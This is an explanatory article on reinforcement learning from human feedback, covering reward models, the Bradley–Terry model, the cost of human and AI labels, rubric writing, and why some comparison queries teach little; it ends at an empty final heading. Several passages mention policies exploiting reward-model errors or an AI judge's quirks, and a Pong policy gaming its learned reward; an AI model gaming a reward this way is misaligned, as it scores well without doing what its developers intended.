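# The limits of learning rewards from human ratings and comparisons

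## How does a machine learn a reward from human ratings and comparisons?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number for how well it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. The policy is the system being trained, which takes in a situation and chooses an action or, in a chatbot's case, writes an answer. Nathan Lambert's 2026 textbook, the RLHF Book, illustrates both with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The reward function gives 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Through trial and error, training might arrive at a policy that runs the heater below 70°F and turns it off otherwise, without anyone having to program that rule.

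The thermostat is an easy case because a thermometer measures what the owner cares about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how anyone would write one. An engineer can write a rough formula, but the robot may then learn behaviour that scores well on it and isn't what the engineer wanted. A person could instead demonstrate the task, but not for a machine with many joints and a body nothing like a human one.

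People can still judge, however. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare them to a sports coach who can't perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help.

Christiano and colleagues trained a separate network, the reward model, to estimate the reward function from a small number of human judgements. They ruled out having a person give every reward because their systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest. The general approach is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

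### The training loop

One of the tasks in the 2017 experiments was to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. The procedure went like this:

1. The policy controls the robot and produces behaviour, which at the start is close to random flailing.
2. The software picks two clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. This pair is a query. The person's answer is the label: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they are equally good, or it is impossible to say. The software throws away answers of the last kind.
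3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far, until its scores agree with people's choices as well as it can manage.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the reward model's score as possible.
5. The changed policy behaves differently, which supplies new clips for new queries.

In practice these steps ran at the same time. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and after less than an hour of it the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

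Returning from the last step to the first matters a good deal. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. They think this happens because the policy moves into situations that the early labels didn't cover. The reward model then captures only part of the true reward, and training maximizes that part.

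Language models go through the same loop with different parts. The situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people, so the policy starts out competent. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reward model is itself a language model, except that developers have replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

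$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{start}}\big)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two policies spread their probability over possible answers, and β sets the penalty's weight. The reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the policy can move far from its starting point and end up exploiting the model's errors. Developers often repeat the whole cycle. Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2, according to the RLHF Book, and the leading models of 2026 go through many.

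### Ratings, comparisons and two senses of "scalar"

People mostly judge behaviour either by rating one example by itself or by comparing two and picking the better one. In Lambert's 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, an annotator rates a sentence about Paris being the capital of France 4 out of 5. In another example, the annotator chooses between the bare answer "Paris" and a longer one that mentions the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the longer one. Some formats add a grade to the comparison. Anthropic's early labelling interface had an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no neutral middle. Lambert adds that almost everyone discards how much better the answer was before training and keeps only which one won.

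The word "scalar", meaning a single number, can describe either the label or the reward, which causes some confusion. Scalar feedback is a label that is itself a number or a grade, such as 7 out of 10 or a thumbs up. A scalar reward is the number that the reward model outputs. This output is always a scalar, whatever form the labels take, because the reinforcement learning algorithm works by maximising a number. Even if a person only ever answers "the left one", the reward model assigns a number to every clip. An objection to numeric ratings is therefore not necessarily an objection to numeric rewards, or the reverse.

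Fitting a reward model to ratings is simple regression. The model predicts the rating a person will give, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. If the person gave a 7 and the model predicted a 5, the squared error is 4.

This method assumes that a 7 means the same thing every time. Knox and Stone (2008) questioned that assumption in *TAMER*. Trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, so a move that earned praise early on may earn nothing later, and they wanted learning methods that give more weight to recent ratings. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents comparisons as a way to avoid inconsistent ratings. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly for this reason. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robotics tasks.

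### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison contains no number, so turning comparisons into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It supposes that each behaviour has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a person choosing A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

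Put another way, the log-odds of choosing A equal the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards. A gap of zero makes the choice a coin flip, and a gap of 3 makes it about 95% certain. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. (For a video clip, r is the sum of the rewards for each moment of the clip.)

To fit the model, training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

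$$\text{loss} \;=\; -\big[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\big]$$

The weights μ record the label. If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the person called it a tie, both are one half. When the person chose one option, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice.

Suppose the reward model gives behaviour A a reward of 1.2 and behaviour B a reward of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, so a vote for A pushes the rewards apart and a vote for B pulls them together. The vote for B has a stronger effect because the prediction was further off.

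Suppose many people compare the same pair and 73% choose A. With a reward gap of 1, the average loss is 0.58. A gap of 0 raises it to 0.69, and a gap of 3 raises it to 0.86, because the model then greatly underestimates how often people choose B. The loss is lowest when the gap reproduces the 73–27 split. The reward model therefore learns how much higher to score A from how often people disagree, even though each label records only which option a person chose.

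People also sometimes choose the wrong clip by mistake. Under the plain formula, a reward gap of 10 gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single careless click produces a large loss and distorts the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps the predicted chance of the "wrong" answer from falling below 5%, which limits the effect of a careless click.

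The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It predicts the same choices for rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 as for 1.2 and 0.2, so comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant. For language models, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since people compare answers to the same prompt. A reward of 3 therefore means only that an answer is probably better than another answer to that prompt with a reward of 2, not that it is good. The unknown constant doesn't harm the training of the policy, because adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best.

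People's choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fitting procedure then settles, given enough data, on the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's real choice probabilities. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. The procedure therefore always returns a reward function, even when no reward function could explain the answers.

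### Where the method came from

The earliest systems borrowed from animal training. Researchers taught robot dogs with "clicker training", and a program called Cobot, which lived in a text-based online world, used the approval of the people there directly as its reward. In 2008, Knox and Stone fitted a model of the trainer's rewards and let the program act on the model's predictions. In their Tetris test, a person watched the pieces land and signalled approval or disapproval. A simple linear model learned to predict those signals from how each move changed the board, and the program played the move with the highest prediction. By its third game it was clearing about 66 lines, while the best of the self-taught programs they listed cleared 5. The self-taught programs eventually played much better than the human-trained one, and one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

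MacGlashan and colleagues interpreted ratings differently in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Trainers tend to stop praising a good action once it has become a habit, so a rating depends on what the learner currently does. Their method, COACH, therefore treats a rating as a judgement of whether an action improves on the learner's current policy.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning from comparisons, using deep neural networks to learn Atari games and control simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. They credit several earlier groups with the basic approach. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then, with small changes in data collection, for ChatGPT. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant from 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without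 a separate reward model.

All of these methods depend on what people can tell the machine, and that sets three limits. Collecting feedback takes money and human time, and using it takes computing power. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) classify the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as a problem that no improvement within RLHF can fully remove. Much of that effort can be wasted, because many comparisons teach the reward model almost nothing. Even if people answer every query carefully and consistently, and the reward model fits their answers well, the learned reward can still leave out something they care about.

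## What does it cost to gather and use human feedback?

Every time developers go round the training loop, they pay for people's answers and for a good deal of computing. A simple account of one round is

$$\text{cost} \;=\; N\,(g + h) \;+\; T \;+\; S$$

N is the number of pairs that people judge. For each pair, g is the cost of generating the two behaviours and h is the cost of having people judge them. T is the cost of retraining the reward model and the policy, and S is the cost of choosing which pairs to show. h depends on how long each judgment takes, what an hour of a person's time costs, and how many people judge each pair. If three people each spend five minutes on a pair and cost $12 an hour, h is $3.

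### The bill in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid each task's true score from the learner and used it only to measure how well the learner did. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The judges compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer. Each robot task got 700 labels, less than an hour of work, and each Atari game got 5,500.

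For the games, Christiano and colleagues counted 5,000 labels as about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which is less than a cent per label. A rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $700 a month and training took about a day, so computing cost about $25. The total was therefore about $61.

On the robot tasks, 700 human labels were enough to train a policy nearly as good as one trained on the true score. The games were harder. The researchers also ran a version in which a program labeled every comparison correctly by checking which clip had scored more, to separate the limits of the method from those of the people. With these perfect labels, the policy came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider but did not match it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels were often about as effective as 40% fewer perfect ones, or roughly 3,300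 perfect labels for 5,500 human ones. The researchers suggest that human labels were less effective because people made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels in a few parts of the game.

However, people sometimes did better than the program. In the racing game Enduro, a policy exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so the true score gives it little to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their answers beat the one trained on the true score.

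Clip length also affects how much human time is needed. A longer clip gives more information per answer but takes longer to watch. Very short clips aren't much quicker to judge, because people need a moment to work out what they are seeing. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time still grew in proportion to length. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as an earlier group that had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour, using less than ten times the human time.

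The main objection about cost is that nobody can watch thousands of hours of training. Christiano and colleagues answered that a reward model cuts the amount of interaction people must supervise by a factor of about a thousand. By that ratio, five hours of labelling replaces about 5,000 hours, which would have cost around $36,000 at the same wage.

They also argued that reducing the number of labels was already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost almost as much as labour. Halving the number of labels would save $18 out of a total of $61. The argument holds for their experiments, but it depends on people answering in four seconds and earning the minimum wage.

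### Why the bill recurs

The $36 estimate also holds only if someone is available to answer queries throughout training. As described above, a Pong player trained only on early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It had about as many labels as the standard version, and a program supplied them without error, so the problem was when they were collected. In the standard version, the researchers spread the labels across training but asked for fewer as it went on. When the policy's experience had doubled, people were answering about half as many queries per unit of training.

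Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain mathematically why fresh labels are worth more. They study direct preference optimisation, the variant that has no separate reward model. Their central quantity is coverage, a number C that is large when the answers people compare are a poor guide to the answers the ideal policy would give. Suppose training should bring the policy's parameters within a distance ε of the ideal ones. Leaving out constants, the number of labels needed is

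$$\text{fixed early set: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{fresh labels each round: } C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For an ε of 0.1, the first expression is 100 times C and the second is 2.3 times C. For an ε of 0.01, they are 10,000 times C and 4.6 times C. The second is smaller because each round of labels improves the policy, which then produces answers that are more informative to compare, while the coverage of a fixed set stays the same. The first expression describes the worst case, and the second holds only if each round is large enough and people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Real savings may be much smaller, but the direction agrees with the Pong result.

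Developers often use fixed sets anyway. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the cost of human feedback and the delay in gathering it. A training run can produce a new policy long before a few thousand people have finished comparing the previous policy's answers. Developers must choose between collecting fewer labels over many rounds, with people on call and computers sometimes idle, and collecting more labels all at once.

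### 25,000 questions about a drawer

A single task can also require tens of thousands of labels. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE, a leading method at the time, needed 25,000 queries to teach a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, and up to 50,000 for some other tasks. A program answered all of these queries. A person taking four seconds per query would need about 28 hours for the drawer task. At the US minimum wage, this would cost only about $200, which a company could easily pay, but few people would spend that long teaching a robot at home.

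Most research on this problem tries to ask better questions. Hejna and Sadigh instead gave the reward model a head start from ten earlier tasks. Opening a window or a door has a lot in common with opening a drawer, so a reward model that has learned the first two shouldn't have to start from nothing. They looked for starting weights ψ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

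L is the cross-entropy loss from the Bradley–Terry model, D_i is the set of labels for old task i, and α is the size of a learning step. The expression inside the outer brackets is the set of weights after one learning step on a task. The goal is therefore to find weights that will be good after a little more training on any of the ten tasks, even if they aren't good at any of them yet. For a new task, the reward model starts from these weights. Each time more labels arrive, it goes back to the starting weights and trains again on all the new task's labels so far.

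On six new tasks, this method generally matched PEBBLE's performance with a twentieth of the queries. A twentieth of 25,000 queries is 1,250, which take about an hour and a half to answer. With that few queries, PEBBLE learned nothing useful. The number was small enough for real people to answer the queries, and the robot used their answers to learn to close a window, which PEBBLE could not do. Hejna and Sadigh also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm, though a program had answered the queries used to train those policies. The arm stopped about 6 cm from its target, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

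The ten earlier tasks also needed labels, which the simulator supplied using its known reward for each task. If people had to provide them, the method would reduce the total labeling work only after it had been used on enough new tasks. Pre-training can also hinder learning. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones, and in one experiment, closing a door, the pre-trained reward model stayed too close to what it had learned before.

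### What a comparison costs for a language model

A person can see in a few seconds which of two robots is closer to a backflip, but comparing two long answers to a difficult question takes much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues timed people as they read a question, a source document and two answers, chose the better answer and briefly explained why. This took 419 seconds on average, about 100 times as long as a comparison in 2017. Comparing answers about images can also be slow. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), which used more than 50 annotators, one question about an image that called for long answers took over eight minutes.

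Developers also need many more comparisons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) puts the human preference labels used to train leading language models in the millions, counting both public and private data. The public datasets are smaller:

- MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has 10,461 pairs. Two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each one, which makes about 42,000 answers.
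- HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 40,476 pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five people judge each pair, and over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

NVIDIA paid for several opinions per pair because a single opinion is hard to check. A preference has no right answer to compare it with, as the label on a photograph of a cat does, so carelessness can look like a difference of taste. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most with each other and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They also excluded tied pairs when they trained the reward model. These steps improve the data, but the discarded judgements still cost money.

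Pay varies enormously. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying ordinary annotators £9 an hour, about $12, to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech. The recruitment platform's fee added a third to the wages, bringing the total cost to about $16 an hour.

Experts cost far more. In January 2026, the recruitment company Mercor was advertising rates from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts (Angelo, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, 2026). By October, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Some workers may earn even more, judging by the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

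These figures allow a rough estimate of the labour cost of a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference. Three judgements for each of 40,476 pairs makes 121,428 judgements. The conversation so far and the two answers together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, so CH-Wang and colleagues' 419 seconds is a plausible time for each judgement. That gives about 14,100 hours of work, which would cost about $226,000 at $16 an hour or $1.4 million at $100 an hour. The true figure probably lies between the two, since just over half the pairs needed people with a science degree, programming experience or fluency in a particular language. Five judgements per pair instead of three would raise the labour cost by two-thirds.

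The computing is cheap by comparison, at least through the training of the reward model. Even at one cent per pair, generating all the answers would cost about $400. Training one of NVIDIA's reward models, which has 70 billion weights, once on this much text takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 28 hours, which would cost less than $100 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. A hundred trial runs would still cost less than $10,000.

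| | Atari game, 2017 | Dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference, estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 5,000 | 121,428 |
| Time per answer | about 4 seconds | about 7 minutes |
| Human time | 5 hours | 14,100 hours |
| Human cost | $36 | $226,000 to $1.4 million |
| Computing | $25, including the policy | under $10,000, before the policy |

The cost of training the policy is the hardest part of T to estimate. The policy must keep generating new answers for the reward model to score, and the cost grows with the size of the policy and the length of the run. A laboratory that trains a very large model for weeks may spend much more on this than on labels. But the 2017 argument that saving labels hardly matters no longer holds for a project of this kind, because halving the number of human answers would save at least $113,000.

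Collecting more feedback from each person while they are already reading can lower the cost. CH-Wang and colleagues asked people to choose the better answer, highlight the phrases they liked or disliked, and tick reasons. This took 455 seconds, 9% longer than the plain comparison. A language model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time. Each rewrite was paired with the version before it, so a single sitting produced about ten pairs. In tests with human judges, the model trained on these pairs scored 1634 on an Elo scale, against 1465 for the model trained on plain comparisons. The experiment was small, with 277 annotated answers and a model of eight billion weights, and the rewrites may not all be improvements. The results suggest that people spend most of their time reading the answers, and that asking them only which is better wastes much of that effort.

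Developers can also collect feedback from people who are reading the answers anyway. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Developers don't pay users for these labels, but users haven't agreed to be careful. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive each user is and using that estimate to choose the training data.

### AI labels and written criteria

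The cheapest way to cut h is to replace the human raters with a language model. In this method, called AI feedback, the model reads the two answers and picks the better one, and the rest of training stays the same. The TikTok study reports the price of human and AI labels for the same kind of work. The 5,000 human labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, so a human label cost nearly 80 times as much. A one-off filtering step added $6 to the AI bill.

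Labelling hate speech is easier than comparing long answers, and a short comment costs less for a model to read. So suppose an AI comparison costs 20 times as much as one of these labels, or about two cents. Judging the 121,428 answers above would then cost about $2,400, roughly a hundredth of the lowest estimate for human labels. AI feedback is also faster, because a model can judge new answers as soon as the policy generates them. This makes it practical to collect fresh labels in every round, and several of the online methods that Kim and colleagues analyse get their labels this way.

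In 2025 the main argument for paying human raters was that they gave better judgments than AI. Wang and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4, which labelled two well-known datasets, picked the better answer 86% of the time on a standard test, while the best reward models trained on human data did substantially better. GPT-4 also favoured its own writing. *MM-RLHF* found that GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers about images. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these results are weak evidence about current AI judges. Regardless of the judge's accuracy, a policy that trains round after round on the same AI judge can overfit to that judge's quirks, with no one outside the loop to notice.

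Many projects now mix the two. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a collection of 40 million pairs, which is far too many for people to read. The first stage had eight rounds:

1. People carefully labelled a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models to check facts or run code, but they had to make the final judgement themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it against the human ones.
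3. They looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong. Language models labelled these, with similar human-labelled pairs in front of them as examples.

This produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, the reward models and language models sorted the rest without further human help, leaving 26 million pairs from the whole collection. The largest reward model trained on them, with eight billion weights, outperformed every earlier open reward model across seven tests. Liu and colleagues also found that removing the human labels or the careful labelling rules made the result worse. People label a small part of such a dataset, but their labels guide the AI judges and show where the reward model fails.

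Experts can do their part before any answers are graded by writing grading criteria, often called rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question must contain, and a language model checks each new answer against the list. A computer can already test whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics for them.

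A feature by The Verge and New York Magazine describes the work. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes its opening, and 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), gives a longer account in Chinese. A writer called Katya followed an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more to Mercor's site, but found it suspicious and left. Some weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an invitation to apply and joined several hundred people on a project for an unnamed client. They made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the results. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager told everyone it was over.

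Writing grading criteria is expensive, but each use adds little cost. If an expert earning $45 an hour takes three hours to write the list for one task, it costs $135, about as much as 73 ordinary human comparisons at $16 an hour. But the policy may write thousands of answers to the same question during training, and the same list can be used to grade them all. Spread over 1,000 answers, the expert's work costs 13.5 cents per answer, plus a cent or two for the AI grader. The list also doesn't go out of date as early comparisons do, because the grader can apply it to whatever the policy writes next. It is still one person's idea, written in advance, of what matters in an answer.

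AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria, according to 科技迷M. They also still pay for a great deal of other human work, even though AI labels are cheap. *Users as Annotators* noted in late 2025 that major companies employed full-time teams to compare answers. Wang and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists to label data, despite having the strongest language models available. More recently, Mercor took in $614 million in six months, 70% more than in the whole previous year, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor's top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These totals don't separate comparisons from criteria or written answers, so they can't show what share of labels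 now comes from AI.

Much of the remaining work needs people who know a subject well. In one project, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour to answer questions such as how to test thousands of genetic variants on a budget of $50,000. The Information reports that OpenAI used the answers to improve its models and that each question took about two hours, so each answer cost about $200. Other people compare answers in specialist fields, write and check criteria, or label the small sets of examples that developers use to test an AI judge. Some work still requires less expertise. After her first project ended, Katya rated a chatbot's conversations with people who seemed to be practising their English, judging whether it had followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

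## Why do some pairs of behaviours teach the learner almost nothing?

A developer pays for seven minutes of someone's time whether the reward model learns a great deal from a comparison or nothing. How much it learns depends in large part on which two behaviours the person sees.

### At most one bit per answer

A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. Suppose a learner has 1,024 candidate reward functions, all equally likely, and people never make mistakes. If half of the candidates predict that people will choose behaviour A and half predict B, the answer rules out 512 of them. A second pair that splits the rest evenly leaves 256. Ten such answers leave one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and no method can guarantee finding the right one with fewer. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give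 the example of an eye doctor, who can find the right lenses among millions of possible prescriptions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times.

Most pairs don't split the candidates so evenly. Suppose 1,023 of them predict A and only one predicts B. The answer will almost certainly be A, which removes a single candidate. One time in 1,024 it will be B, which settles everything. The average information is

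$$\frac{1}{1024}\log_2 1024 \;+\; \frac{1023}{1024}\log_2\frac{1024}{1023} \;\approx\; 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

or about a ninetieth of what an even split provides. A learner that could only ask questions like this would need about 512 answers on average. An evenly splitting question doesn't always exist, as Nowak (2009) notes in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, so sometimes even the best available pair teaches less than a full bit.

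### Each answer cuts the space of weights

Robotics researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the behaviour. Suppose a robot carries coffee across an office, and the reward subtracts m points for every minute it takes and s points for every spoonful it spills. The learner has to find m and s.

Each possible combination of weights is a point on a graph, with m on one axis and s on the other. In the first query, trip A takes a minute less than trip B but spills one more spoonful. The person chooses A, so m must be larger than s, which rules out every point on one side of a straight line. In the next query, A again saves a minute but spills two more spoonfuls than B, and the person chooses B. So m is less than 2s, and the remaining points form a narrow wedge.

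Now the robot shows a pair in which A saves three minutes and spills one more spoonful. Every point in the wedge predicts that the person will choose A. The line for this question does not cross the wedge, so the answer rules out none of its points.

The same thing happens with any number of features. If w is the list of weights and φ(A) is the list of A's feature values, choosing A means that

$$w\cdot\big(\varphi(A)-\varphi(B)\big) \;>\; 0$$

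With three features, the line becomes a plane through three-dimensional space. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of its plane. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, call the weights that remain after all the answers the feasible set. An error-free answer teaches the learner something only if its plane passes through that set.

Once earlier answers have ruled out most of the possible rewards, the learner can usually work out the answer to a randomly picked pair without asking. Jamieson and Nowak studied how to rank items by preference when each item is a known point in space and people prefer items closer to some ideal point. Ranking by a weighted sum of features is a special case. With 100 items and two dimensions, their counting formula gives about 12 million possible orders, so the learner needs at least 24 answers. If it picks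 pairs at random, it needs at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs for even a 50% chance of determining the order. In simulations with 100 items, a learner that skipped every question whose answer it could already work out never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum. A usable reward model doesn't need the exact order of every item, so random pairs are less wasteful in practice than they are in this problem.

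### Features that never vary

Suppose there is also a dog in the office, and the person would take off 50 points each time the robot bumped into it. The dog happens to be away while the robot records its trips. Trip A takes two minutes and spills one spoonful, and trip B takes three minutes and spills nothing. With 1.5 points off per minute and 1 per spoonful, the rewards are:

- A: −1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 50 × 0 = −4
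- B: −1.5 × 3 − 1 × 0 − 50 × 0 = −4.5

The reward gap is 0.5, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose A 62% of the time. The gap would still be 0.5 if the person didn't care about the dog, or if they wanted the robot to hit it and gave 50 points for each hit. All three reward functions make the same prediction for every pair from this office, so a million more labels from it would not show which one is right. The gap would also be 0.5 if the robot bumped into the dog exactly once on every trip, because the penalty would lower both rewards by 50 and cancel out.

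Every cut is parallel to the axis for the reward weight on the dog, so the feasible set stays infinitely long in that direction. A fitting procedure that favours small weights will set this one to zero. The robot will then behave as if the dog doesn't matter, even though its learned reward matches every label the trainers gave.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If the behaviours possible in one environment never differ in some direction of the weight space, even unlimited perfect feedback from that environment can't determine the reward weights in that direction. Feedback from another environment, where behaviours differ in that direction, can rule out some of the remaining rewards. The same problem arises when features always change together. If saving a minute always means losing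 exactly one spoonful of coffee, the learner can tell from the labels whether people like the trade, but not how much weight they give to time and coffee separately.

When labels are limited, a feature that rarely varies is almost as bad as one that never does. Larian and colleagues tested learners in small grid worlds where touching lava had by far the largest penalty of the four features. Two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so many comparisons taught the learner nothing about that penalty. Emergency stops, in which the teacher halts the robot partway, worked better there because they tended to come just before the robot entered the lava.

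### Four ways to waste a query

Sometimes the learner can already predict which behaviour people will choose. If it predicts A with 99% confidence, their answer provides at most 0.08 bits of information on average. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Early in training, even a lopsided pair is worth showing because the reward model hasn't learned anything yet. After a few hundred labels, pairing a clip of a robot walking with one of it lying on its back is probably a waste of time.

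Two behaviours can also be too similar for a person to compare usefully. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe a car that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would divide the range in half and provide a full bit of information if the owner could answer reliably, but nobody can feel a difference of 0.2 mph. Bıyık and colleagues measure the value of a question as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely, and the person would choose A 55% of the time under one and 45% under the other. The learner's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's is 0.993 bits, so the answer is worth about 0.007 bits. If the percentages were 95%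 and 5%, it would be worth 0.71 bits, a hundred times as much.

*S-EPOA* (2024) reports that when people compared pairs of robot clips whose true scores the researchers knew, their answers matched those scores less often as the difference in score shrank. If people instead say that two clips are too similar to compare, the usual practice is to discard the label, according to *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

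Repetition is a problem mainly when developers send out queries in batches. Suppose a batch of 1,000 pairs includes 50 that all test whether a minute is worth a spoonful of coffee. Each is a good question when the learner selects it, because no answers have come back yet. But if people answer without error, the first answer makes the other 49 unnecessary. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats diversity as especially important when a learner asks many questions at once.

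Finally, an answer can improve the reward model without improving the policy if it concerns behaviour that the policy will never produce. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a learner that had to cross a 10-by-10 square to reach a goal. Random selection and another common way of choosing queries mostly picked clips from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. When the researchers used only recent clips, the policy learned considerably faster, even though the learned reward could differ from the true one. On simulated walking robots, drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the policy's whole history made the results worse.

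It's harder to be sure that a query is a waste when it concerns behaviour the policy doesn't currently produce. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning to pick up blocks and instead receives advice about not harming people. The advice doesn't help with the blocks, but it would matter a great deal once the robot worked near people. A policy may also avoid some behaviour because earlier labels gave it a low reward. If the learner only asks about what the policy has done recently, that behaviour may never appear in a query.

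### How many answers does a close pair take?

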